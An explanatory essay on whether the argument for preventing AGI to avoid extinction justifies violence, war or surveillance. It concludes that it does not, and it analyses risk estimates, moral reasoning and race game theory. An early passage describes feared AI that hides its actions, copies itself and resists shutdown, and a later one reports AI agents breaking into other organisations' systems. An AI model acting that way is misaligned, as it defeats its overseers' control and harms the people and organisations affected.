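# Preventing AGI to avoid extinction: the argument, and whether it justifies extreme acts

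## What is the argument, and which extreme acts is it said to justify?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people can. Many researchers expect it to be followed by superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human or group of humans. Extinction risk from AI is the chance that such systems kill every human being. People in the industry call this risk "p(doom)", but according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some of them mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

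The prevention argument is that AGI may well kill everyone and can be prevented, so it should be. The extremes objection is that anyone who reasons this way must also accept private violence (unlawful force against people or property by individuals or groups acting without state authority), war, or surveillance of everybody, since no harm these acts caused could be worse than extinction. Some critics use the objection to discredit the fear of AGI, while others use it to warn about what that fear might lead people to do.

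### Why some researchers expect to lose control

Engineers train a modern AI system by running a program that adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, rather than writing its aims into it line by line. A good score shows how the system behaves under test, but not what it is aiming at or how it will behave once it can tell a test from real use. Researchers call making an AI's aims match its makers' intentions "alignment", and nobody yet has a method that reliably does this for a system cleverer than the people checking it.

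The second half of the worry is that a capable system with slightly wrong aims would have reason to hide what it was doing, copy itself and resist being switched off, even without malice toward people. Almost any long-range aim is easier to reach for a system that keeps running, has money and computers, and cannot be corrected. Axios describes the feared result as an attack on infrastructure or the making of biological or chemical weapons. The danger grows if AI systems do the research that produces their successors, because people may have little time to notice a fault before a much stronger system inherits it. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies named this risk in a signed statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI research if necessary.

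Step 1 of the argument therefore requires four things, all of which must hold: AI becomes capable enough, its aims diverge from ours, people fail to catch this in time, and the outcome is death for everyone rather than a lesser disaster. Sceptics differ over which of these they dispute.

The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calls most of the doom scenarios "preposterous" and disputes the first link in the argument. He holds that the scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that can rise without limit, whereas any real intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that his case doesn't depend on that view of intelligence. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent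 than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that no one has a good reason to think the limit lies just below the human level. He adds that general ability is a meaningful idea, because the models best at translating also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics.

The record favours Alexander on this link. Within a few years, language models went from failing to add one trophy to two to solving research problems in mathematics. But the argument from GPT-3 to GPT-9 is only about capability. Pinker also doubts that greater intelligence brings a desire for power, a theme of his November interview with Michael Shermer (2026), *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*. The worried researchers can answer that no such desire is required, because power is useful for nearly any aim. The main disagreement is therefore whether trained systems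 will pursue long-range aims steadily enough for that usefulness to matter, which is much harder to judge from test scores than capability is.

Other sceptics do not address how AI would cause extinction. Carl Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill others than of the AI itself. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the AI industry imposed the extinction story on everyone else, and that the right response is to challenge this framing rather than debate the probabilities. Ball has a point about deference, since journalists have often treated a job at an AI company as proof of foresight. But marketing explains warnings from a company's press office better than it explains warnings from people who left. Ball notes that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for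 his work on AI, resigned from Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, according to Axios, judged that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would need to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown. This finding is reassuring, but it applies only to the systems assessed, and AI models change every few months.

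### How far the estimates range

AI researchers' estimates of the risk of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" from AI ranged from 0% to 100% in a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, according to Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median as 5% and the average as 16.2%, which is higher because a minority gave very high estimates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a lower average, 14.4%, when the question covered only the next 100 years.

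More recent numbers come from individual researchers and from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of forecasters whose results appear in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three estimates by people who work or have worked at the leading companies. Alexander's own figure appears in Pinker's later essay *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). Pinker opens that essay by attacking a forecast Alexander helped write, in which an AI behaves well until people trust it and then exterminates them as an obstacle.

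| Who | Outcome | Period or condition | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | By 2100 | Median 2% if AI advances slowly to 2030, 10% if rapidly | *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* |
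| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction | Next decade | Over 10% | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Extinction | No date | About 50% | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction | Three years, with no regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
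| Scott Alexander | Extinction | No date | One in five to one in three | Pinker |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Catastrophe | No date | 10–25% | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton | "Doom" | No date | 10–20% | Axios |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | "Doom" | No date | 99.99% | Axios |

The rows measure different things. Williams assumes that nobody slows down, which is what advocates of prevention want to change. The expert panel's threshold is the death of a tenth of humanity, so a consistent forecaster's figure for extinction by that route could not be higher. The panel's rapid scenario is more relevant here because it describes AI that matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

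The answer also depends on who is asked. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's average answer before the talks began was about 50%, but people who attend such events are not a random sample. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with far less spread than among the human experts. The models learned from what humans had already written on the subject, so their answers add little independent evidence.

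Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complains that such percentages sound scientific but rest on no data. Hinton largely agrees, telling CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "just giving you their gut feeling". There are no past AGIs from which to compute a rate. But without data, neither a sceptic's confident 0% nor a pessimist's confident 99% is justified. The prevention argument does not need a high number. A 5% chance of killing some 8 billion people is 400 million expected deaths, which is why step 1 is only that AGI "may well" kill everyone.

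### The six steps

Written out in full, the reasoning that critics attribute to opponents of AGI runs as follows.

1. AGI may well kill everyone.
2. It can be prevented.
3. So it should be prevented.
4. Extinction is so bad that any act lowering its chance is justified.
5. Private violence, war or universal surveillance would lower it.
6. So these acts are justified.

Steps 1 to 3 are the prevention argument, which a *Current Affairs* headline sums up as "If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist". As policy, they usually lead to a legal ban on building AGI or superintelligence, either for a fixed period or permanently. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a treaty of this kind and argues that it would have to include all the relevant companies and governments. Step 3 follows from steps 1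 and 2 only on the unstated assumption that prevention would not do more harm than good.

Steps 4 to 6 are the extremes objection. Step 6 does not follow from steps 1 to 3. Suppose that AGI carries a 20% risk of extinction, that a treaty with inspections would stop it, and that governments ought to sign. Suppose also that it is wrong to kill an innocent engineer, even to reduce that risk a little. These claims are consistent, and they make the first three steps true and the sixth false. A duty to prevent something does not make every means of preventing it acceptable. For example, the duty to prevent drunk driving does not permit a neighbour to set fire to parked cars. If AGI should be prevented, it follows only that some acceptable means ought to be used.

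Steps 4 and 5 together imply step 6. If every act that lowers the chance of extinction is justified, and private violence lowers it, then private violence is justified. This inference is valid and does not use step 3. Steps 1 and 2 matter only as background to step 5, because attacking AGI projects cannot lower the risk from AGI unless that risk exists and something can be done about it.

A person can therefore accept the whole prevention argument and still reject the extreme acts by denying step 4 or step 5. Denying step 4 is a moral claim that some acts are wrong even when they reduce the risk, or that the reduction must be large enough to justify the harm. Denying step 5 is a factual claim, which has to be assessed separately for violence by individuals, war between states and universal surveillance because each would affect AI development differently. Each could also raise the risk in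 one way while lowering it in another, and step 5 requires that it lower the risk overall.

Many uses of lawful force also fall between a ban and the extreme acts. Lawful force is force that states use under published rules, so people can foresee it and avoid it by obeying the rules. Police use it when they close an unlicensed laboratory. Accepting this kind of force does not commit someone to step 4, which covers *any* act.

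Critics do not always separate the steps either. A reader commenting on the newsletter Human Progress partly accepts step 1, conceding that AI could be dangerous, but objects to steps 4 to 6, criticizing how quickly some of the movement's leaders began advocating "extraordinary measures".

### How the slide works: Barnett's parody

The most concise demonstration of the slide is a parody, *Shutting down AI is not enough. We need to destroy all technology*. Matthew Barnett (2023) posted it on 1 April 2023 on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place. It imitates an article in TIME in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had just called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs (the long computations that produce new models).

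The parody praises the halt as an improvement but argues that it is too weak, because if any technology survives, people may rebuild civilisation and, some centuries later, start training large models again. It therefore calls for eliminating all technology, including sharpened stones and hand axes, and then for everyone to forget how to make fire. Because natural selection might also make people cleverer, Barnett proposes a limit on how much food anyone may obtain, to be lowered over the generations. To enforce it, somebody must count the gazelles that each tribe hunts and be willing to strangle the members of a tribe that catches too many.

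Barnett justifies each demand with the same claim: "If a single exception is made, that increases the probability" of new training runs. He never says how large the increase is, or asks how much the exception would benefit the people who would keep their axes. He briefly considers an exception for knowledge that prevents disease, but says he would drop even that if it complicated matters.

The driving premise is step 4. Compare two rules for deciding whether to forbid something. The first forbids it whenever doing so lowers the chance of catastrophe at all. The second forbids it only when

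*Δp × L > C*,

where *Δp* is the drop in the probability of catastrophe, *L* is how bad the catastrophe would be, and *C* is the cost of the prohibition. Under the second rule, a ban on training runs might pass while a ban on hand axes fails, because *Δp* for an axe is minute and *C* is enormous. But let *L* be infinite, as "nothing is worse than extinction" can suggest, and the second rule turns into the first: any drop in probability, however small, outweighs any finite cost. After that there is no place to stop between a data centre and a campfire.

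Readers took the joke further in the comments, where one proposed that only a lifeless planet would be safe and another recommended destroying the universe. These additions make a second flaw in Barnett's text easier to see. His programme minimises the chance of AI but fails to protect the people it was meant to protect. Humans without fire or medicine, on shrinking rations, would be much more likely to die out from other causes. Anyone who took step 4 seriously and counted extinction from every source would have to reject Barnett's plan.

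A commenter called Portia objected to reasoning in which the horror scenario "always wins", however low or uncertain its probability, with no limit on how much one may destroy for the sake of safety. Her objection applies to anyone who refuses to weigh the downsides of prevention, but it does not apply to someone who has weighed the downsides of a treaty and still thinks it worthwhile.

### From 2022 to the autumn of 2026

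Few people argued publicly for preventing AGI before Katja Grace's 2022 essay in favour of slowing AI down. Yudkowsky's article and Barnett's parody followed in the spring of 2023. That year hundreds of researchers and executives also signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and treaty drafts began to appear. Private violence was only a thought experiment until the attack on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in April 2026.

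Over the following months, AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' systems. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him with the estimate in the table. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", The Jerusalem Post reported in *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Paul Christiano, a long-standing figure in AI safety, said publicly that he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Within days, Amodei published an essay asking companies and countries to cooperate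 in pacing the most advanced AI.

President Trump refused, telling reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". But in the five national polls compared in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Justin Hendrix, 2026), between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, though each pollster worded the question differently. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Tim Sandle, 2026) covered a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems.

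Alexander and Pinker argued over step 1 in open letters that same autumn, after Pinker declined Alexander's challenge to a public debate. By late November, the other end of the argument was being debated in public too. At a panel on AGI at the New York Times's DealBook event, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in training the most advanced models. The neurotechnology entrepreneur Max Hodak answered that a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state", according to Ana Maria Constantin's *DealBook AGI panel* (2026). Hodak's reply differs a little from step 4 because it concerns what enforcing a ban would take, and one can accept it without believing that high stakes excuse everything.

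## Does an unacceptable conclusion show that the danger is not real?

Critics sometimes run the six steps backwards. They begin with the horror of the last step, that violence or war would be justified, and conclude that the first must be false. Written as a formal argument, it goes:

- If AGI may well kill everyone, then terrible acts to stop it are justified.
- Those acts are not justified.
- So it is false that AGI may well kill everyone.

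This is a reductio, an argument that rejects a claim because something false or unacceptable follows from it. The form is valid, as in "If it had rained, the street would be wet; the street is dry; so it has not rained." Hardly anyone in the debate disputes that the acts are wrong. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) condemns violence without exception as both immoral and ineffective, even though he thinks AI will likely kill everyone. The part of the argument still open to dispute is therefore its opening "if" sentence.

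### What the "if" sentence leaves out

The "if" sentence goes from step 1 to step 6 without steps 4 and 5. With those steps included, it is "If AGI may well kill everyone, *and* any act that lowers the chance of that is justified, *and* violence would lower it, then violence is justified." Someone who denies that violence is justified can conclude only that at least one of the three premises is false.

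Critics who skip the two extra steps may be arguing in good faith. The post *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms* points out that in public argument, "X is worse than Y" often sounds like an endorsement of causing Y to avoid X, unless the speaker carefully rules that out. So someone who says extinction would be worse than any war may seem to be asserting step 4 when they are only comparing two disasters.

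The moral verdict counts more directly against step 4 than against the other two claims. Step 4 is a general rule about which acts are permissible, so a case where it permits something monstrous is a counterexample. Philosophers routinely test moral rules this way, and Barnett's parody, which uses hand axes, is one such test.

Step 1 is a claim about what machines will do, and the verdict that attacking AI researchers is wrong cannot refute it. Someone could be sure of that verdict because they think such attacks would be wrong even if AGI were about to kill everyone. In that case they reject the "if" sentence, which the reductio needs. Or they may think the attacks are wrong because there is no such emergency. But then their verdict already assumes that the danger is unreal, so they cannot use it as proof.

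People sometimes infer facts from moral verdicts. If a medical board clears a surgeon of wrongdoing, we infer that the patient probably needed the operation. We can do this because the board examined the facts before it gave its verdict. People's revulsion at arson isn't based on evidence about future AGI, so we can't infer from it that the danger is not real.

Yudkowsky's essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (April 2026), published after the attack on Altman's home, calls this inference an appeal to consequences, the fallacy of rejecting a claim because it would be bad if people believed it. He argues that the inference has absurd implications. If no claim that could be used to argue for violence can be true, then we can know, without studying minds or machines, that either no mind can surpass the human brain or every problem of controlling such a mind will turn out to be easy. The laws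 of physics would also have to depend on the political uses of each situation.

Yudkowsky's charge is fair against the loose version of the objection, which says that belief in extinction might lead someone to violence. It is less fair to the formal version, which is a reductio. A reductio concerns what a claim implies, regardless of what happens when people believe it, and is a standard method in mathematics. The formal version fails because it leaves out two steps. But the critic still has to explain why we should reject step 1 rather than step 4 or 5, and if the only reason is fear of what believers may do, Yudkowsky's charge applies after all.

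### What the objection gets right

An unacceptable conclusion can still be a sign that an argument contains a mistake, even before anyone has found it. Europeans who burned witches relied on a moral premise, that a community may kill to protect itself, and a factual one, that witches were harming their neighbours. The factual premise was false, and horror at the burnings would have been a good reason to check it. Many other atrocities have also been justified by invented threats.

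How much should such a result lower one's confidence in step 1? That depends on how much one trusted the other steps. Let *p* be the probability one first gave to step 1, and *q* the probability that steps 4 and 5 are both true, treating the two as independent. After learning that the three claims cannot all be true, the new probability of step 1 is

*p′ = p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)*.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the danger is real and a 1% chance that steps 4 and 5 are both true. Accepting the verdict against violence would lower their estimate of the danger only to 49.7%. If they gave the two steps an 80% chance instead, it would fall to about 17%, and it would reach zero only if they were certain of both. The reductio therefore gives a strong reason to doubt the danger to someone who is convinced that high stakes excuse everything and that violence works, but almost none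 to someone who doubted both from the start. Even this calculation overstates the critic's case, because it treats the verdict against violence as new evidence about the world.

The warning also applies to one's own reasoning. If an argument depends on six independent claims, each 90% likely, the chance that all six are true is only 53%, and a person under stress may overestimate the likelihood of each one. The software engineer Sean Goedecke (2026), in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, holds that one should follow a strong intuition over a convincing-sounding argument that conflicts with it. He applies this to AI risk, which seems to him "just too silly to credit", though he admits that the recent behaviour of AI agents bears out many of the old worries.

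This rule works well for violence, because someone who concludes that they should kill a stranger is far more likely to have made a mistake than to have found an exception. It is a weaker reason to doubt the danger itself, because fewer claims have to be true. Step 1 depends on four conditions, while the case for violence depends on those four plus steps 4 and 5. Wrongly dismissing a real danger is also worse than wrongly distrusting an argument for violence, because people then take no precautions, whereas distrusting the argument usually does little harm. The feeling that a claim is silly is a poor guide to new technology, since intuitions come from experience and nobody has any experience of AGI.

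In the LessWrong post *If you really believed X, you would do violence about it*, Cole Wyeth compares the reaction to an immune response. He grants that ideas which incite drastic acts are dangerous and that people are often right to reject them immediately, but he thinks the response is mistaken here. Most people who take in the whole set of ideas about AI risk do not become violent, but outsiders reject these ideas because they resemble ones that would make people violent. Unlike the witch-hunters, who described the threat to justify the burning, most people who warn about AGI do so to argue for a law.

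### "If you really believed this, you would attack the labs"

A related challenge is that people who really expected AGI to kill their children would attack the companies building it, so believers who don't attack them can't really expect it. After the attack on Altman's home, Mowshowitz collected more than half a dozen versions of this argument from social media, several of them taunts. One poster told believers to have the courage of their convictions or be quiet.

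At most, this argument shows that people who claim to believe in the danger do not. Some people go further, as the title of Wyeth's post makes clear, and infer "X is false" from "you do not believe X". But smoking causes cancer even if a doctor who warns against it smokes and does not believe the warning. Similarly, if every researcher who gave a 10% or 50% chance of extinction were lying, their estimates would lose their value as testimony. This would weaken the public case, much of which rests on testimony, but the reasons for expecting trained systems to pursue unwanted aims would be as strong or weak as before.

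The challenge does not even show that the believer is insincere, because it too has hidden premises. A reader who replied to Wyeth listed some of them: that the violence within one's power would meaningfully change or delay the outcome, that the people within reach are responsible for it, and that no backlash would make things worse. Another is that the believer does not think violence is wrong. Someone who rejects any of these premises can stay peaceful however much they fear extinction. Yudkowsky compares the believer to a parent whose child may have terminal cancer. It makes no sense to ask how sure the parent must be of the diagnosis before they start killing puppies, because killing puppies does not cure cancer.

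One of his readers objected that attackers do not think like that. They pick people whom they take to be causing the harm, so a closer comparison would be a parent who attacks smokers. The correction improves the analogy and leaves the point standing: what separates the attacker from the peaceful believer is a view about what the act would achieve, or about whether it is permissible, rather than a higher estimate of the risk. (Whether an attack could in fact slow AGI is a separate question of evidence.)

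*AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology*, an April 2026 article in the newsletter Dossier, accepts that the movement's condemnations of violence seem sincere, but asks what moral framework permits people who believe AGI threatens extinction to do no more than write op-eds and give speeches. The article assumes that most of them are utilitarians, who judge acts by their total good and bad results, and concludes that their ethics has "no logical ceiling on justified action".

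That is a fair criticism of anyone who holds step 4. But a utilitarian also needs step 5, and many people are not utilitarians. Goedecke, for example, calls himself a deontologist, meaning he believes certain acts are wrong whatever their results. Believers who say only that violence would fail do invite the question of whether they would support it if it worked. When pressed on this, Yudkowsky denied having said he would favour terrorism if it worked, and pointed to an older essay of his against letting ends justify means. Mowshowitz explains the emphasis on violence failing by saying that nearly everyone already agrees it is immoral, so its uselessness is what needs arguing.

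He also describes how the challenge traps believers. They count as a menace others must stop if they endorse violence, and as frauds others can ignore if they reject it. Since either answer counts against them, the challenge cannot measure their sincerity.

A better test is whether believers ask for lawful measures in proportion to the danger they describe. Soares thinks some advocates have failed it. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he argues that politicians took an AI safety bill for an attempt by established companies to shut out competitors, partly because it asked for things like annual reports, which are far too weak a response to a threat to everyone's life. By the same standard, calling for a treaty to halt the work is good evidence of sincerity, and so is Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Liron Shapira, another campaigner, accepts this standard and says that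 he and his allies do act as though the risk were urgent, and that they reject lawless violence.

The researchers who fear AGI and go on building it look worse by this measure. Goedecke defends their honesty, noting that Yudkowsky has been publishing papers on the danger since at least 2008, long before there was an AI boom to promote. Many of those who stay in the industry believe that a superintelligence able to end humanity could also save it, and that if someone is going to build one, it should be someone careful. This view may be self-serving, and a high salary makes it easier to believe, but it is consistent and explains their conduct without assuming that they secretly think AI is safe.

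### The same test applied to nuclear war

The decades after 1945 help test the sincerity challenge, because millions of people feared nuclear war then but did nothing violent to prevent it. The psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed more than 50 studies, mostly surveys of American adults, in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986). On average, people surveyed in Pittsburgh put the chance of nuclear war within their lifetimes at one in three, and people surveyed in Chicago put it at one in two. About 70% of Americans rated their chances of surviving one as poor. In a Gallup poll at the end of 1983, reported in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, 52% put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or higher.

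Fiske wrote that "most people do nothing" about the threat of nuclear war. Although 77% favoured a mutual freeze on nuclear arms, most did not join an organisation, write to a politician or sign a petition, let alone attack a weapons plant. She found no evidence that people expected their actions to make any difference.

The United States and the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads between them in 1983, and these Americans' inaction was not evidence about whether the missiles were dangerous. The challenge's reasoning would imply that they did not believe in the danger and, with the further step from "you do not believe X" to "X is false", that there was no danger.

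Fiske's evidence partly supports a sceptic who says the fear was shallow, since people seldom worried about the war they predicted and pictured it mostly in the abstract. But in the savings study's telephone surveys from 1990, people who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving money, as one would expect if they doubted they would live to spend it. This is a correlation, and gloomy people may save less for other reasons, but it fits the view that belief affects what people do when they expect to benefit from their own actions.

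The people most alarmed by the bomb did act, mostly by trying to influence governments. In 1946, Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard founded a committee to warn the public and press for international control of nuclear weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell went much further. According to David Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?*, Russell favoured a conditional threat of war against the Soviet Union, meant to prevent war. So sincere fear can lead to drastic proposals, though Russell's was for states to carry out, and he did not take up arms himself.

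The same puzzle has come up with climate change. In 2007 the novelist John Lanchester, writing in the London Review of Books, found it "strange and striking" that climate activists had committed no terrorism, and wondered whether even they could not quite bring themselves to believe in the problem. Most of his essay sets out the evidence that the planet is warming, and he did not treat the lack of terrorism as a reason to reject it. The climate writer Andreas Malm later named the puzzle "Lanchester's paradox" and, according to an essay from Verso Books, concluded that activists should start acting as if they meant what they said. Taunting believers about their sincerity can therefore make them more militant instead of making them doubt the danger.

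### Violence against people who delay AI

Some people hold that slowing AI will kill millions by delaying the cures it could bring. In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that the deaths that the blocked AI would have prevented are "a form of murder", as Rachyl Jones (2023) reported in *Marc Andreessen just dropped a ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’*.

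The same six steps can be applied to his claim: delay may cause millions of deaths; it can be prevented; so it should be prevented; any act that reduces the number of deaths is justified; violence against regulators and campaigners would reduce that number; so that violence is justified. Mowshowitz reports that some enthusiasts have threatened opponents of AI on exactly this reasoning, and he quotes Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, as saying that an investor had called for violence against him.

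Few people would use the reductio against Andreessen's claim that delaying AI would lead to deaths. It would be odd to argue that AI will cure no diseases because attacking regulators is wrong, or that Andreessen must secretly expect nothing from AI medicine because he has attacked nobody. The number of deaths would depend on drug discovery, clinical trials and how soon patients get the results.

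The cases differ in scale, because extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. But a rule that compares only the deaths an act prevents with the deaths it causes would also allow killing to save a million people, if the killing worked. It could be true both that AGI might kill everyone and that delaying it might lead to millions of deaths that a safe version would have prevented. If stakes alone justified violence, an engineer and a campaigner could each be entitled to attack the other. That is a good reason to reject the moral rule, but it isn't evidence about how dangerous AGI is or how many diseases it could cure.

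## Why has AGI not simply been banned, and what would a ban require?

Step 2 of the prevention argument is that AGI can be prevented. In one sense this is plainly true, because somebody has to build AGI, and the only known way is to run huge computations on many thousands of specialised chips. The physicist Anthony Aguirre writes in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, that because these computations are so difficult and expensive, it is in a sense easy not to do them.

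No country has banned AGI, although some of the people racing to build it, including Elon Musk, have warned that it could end civilisation. Musk has indicated that he takes part because the race would go on without him, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Every developer can reason this way, and if they all do, they will build AGI even though none of them wanted it built.

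### A race between two developers

This reasoning can be modeled as a game in which two developers each choose whether to race to AGI or stop. If both stop, each earns 45 from the AI it already has. If both race and humanity survives, they share the market and earn 50 each. If only one races and humanity survives, it earns 100 and the other earns 0. If humanity goes extinct, each loses 1,000. The numbers are made up, but they reflect that each developer would most like to win alone.

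Let *p* be the chance that a race kills everyone, whether one developer races or both do. The average payoffs are then:

- 100 − 1,100*p* for racing alone
- 50 − 1,050*p* for racing against the other
- −1,000*p* for stopping while the other races
- 45 for each if both stop

| What the developers do | At a 1% risk of extinction | At a 10% risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 39.5 each | −55 each |
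| One races, the other stops | 89 for the racer, −10 for the other | −10 for the racer, −100 for the other |
| Both stop | 45 each | 45 each |

At 1%, each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the other stops, racing brings 89 and stopping brings 45. If the other races, racing brings 39.5 and stopping loses 10. So both race and get 39.5, although both would get 45 if they stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promises to stop don't solve it, because each developer gains by breaking its promise. A government fine of 50 for racing does, because stopping then becomes the better choice in both cases. Both developers would stop, so neither would have to pay the fine.

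As the risk *p* rises, racing alone loses value faster than any other option. Once *p* is above 5%, its value, 100 − 1,100*p*, is less than the 45 from a mutual halt, so each developer prefers to stop if the other stops. At 10%, a developer that broke a mutual halt would give up a certain 45 for an average loss of 10. But if its rival races, a developer still does better by racing too, since it loses 55 instead of 100. Mutual halting and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and which one happens depends on what each developer expects the other to do. This is called a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare.

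How much trust does a halt need? In this game, a developer should stop if it thinks the other will stop with a probability above

*(50 − 50p) / (1,050p − 5)*.

The more dangerous the race, the less trust a halt requires. At a 6% risk of extinction, each side needs 81% confidence in the other. At 10% it needs 45%, and at 20% only about 20%. Inspectors could make a halt possible by raising that confidence. At a 10% risk, raising it from 30% to 50% on each side would be enough to turn a race into a halt.

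Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, reaches a similar conclusion with different numbers in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He imagines a country that puts the chance of extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. The country has good reason to rush if its rival is rushing, but if the rival is holding back, rushing would add 40 percentage points of extinction risk, which victory may well not be worth. Carlsmith adds that pessimism can be self-fulfilling, because a government that assumes its rival will cheat will race, which gives the rival a reason to race too.

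This analysis assumes that both developers agree on *p*. Suppose one thinks the risk is 1% and the other thinks it is 10%. The first will race regardless, and the second, knowing this, does better to race too. Inspection doesn't help, because it addresses mistrust, and the problem here is disagreement about the danger. That disagreement may be the most important thing the game leaves out, since AI researchers' estimates range from 0% to 100%.

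The 5% threshold also depends on the payoffs. If the loss from extinction is 10,000 instead of 1,000, the threshold drops to about 0.5%, so comparing 5% with the survey figures can't show which side of the threshold the real world is on. The game also assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If each project had its own independent 10% chance of killing everyone, two projects would carry a 19% risk. When the other side raced, racing too would lose 149.5 on average, while stopping would lose 100. Each side would then do better by stopping, whatever the other did.

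Real developers can also slow down by degrees, watch one another for years and share what they learn about safety. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, built a spreadsheet model with some of these features. In one of her examples, unsafe AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom, the opponent devotes no effort to safety, and a player who works only on safety gives up any chance of finishing first. The player still does best to work only on safety, because half of that work carries over to the opponent, who will build the AGI. A different carry-over rate could reverse the answer, and Grace claims only that it is not obvious whether to speed up or slow down.

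Finally, the race has more than two players, and most of humanity is not among them. People with no share in the winnings would still die if the race went badly, so they have reason to want a halt at a lower level of risk than the developers would. Within one country, a government can act for them by imposing the fine. Carlsmith thinks it reasonable to require AI companies to show that their systems are safe in at least as much detail as is required for nuclear plants and airliners, with a neutral third party certifying the result. Between countries, nobody can impose a fine, and most of the doubt about step 2 comes from this.

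### Would restraint hand the lead to someone else?

Scott Alexander raised this worry in an August 2022 post, also released as the Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Machine Alignment Monday 8/8/22*. He imagines Greenpeace and Exxon belonging to one friendly "fossil fuel community", which is roughly how he saw relations between AI safety researchers and AI companies. He suggests that people who think AI could end the world should perhaps be less friendly and lobby for rules that slow the industry down, without doing anything violent or illegal.

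He then gives reasons against this, which Grace summarises. A campaign to slow AI would mostly slow the United States, so less careful countries would reach AGI first. It would also discourage the most careful companies more than the reckless ones. Coordinating the whole world to avoid this seems extremely hard. The campaign would also make enemies of the AI companies, whose goodwill safety researchers need.

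Alexander's own examples of successful regulation support the first of these points. He notes that American restrictions on nuclear power effectively stopped the industry there, while France went on to get most of its electricity from reactors. Whether one country builds nuclear power stations hardly matters to people in other countries. But if AGI can kill everyone, one country's restraint protects nobody unless the others follow.

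Scott Alexander does not think every technology is a race. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, he points out that nobody sets American car policy to win a car race against China. AI might be an exception, partly because a developer who cares about alignment may need to reach dangerous capabilities before one who doesn't. By late 2025 he had grown less worried that caution would hurt America in a race with China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* concludes that safety work affects that race so little that even the direction of the effect is uncertain. By his figures, as summarised in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, the United States has roughly ten times China's computing power, while safety rules add at most 1–2% to the cost of training a model.

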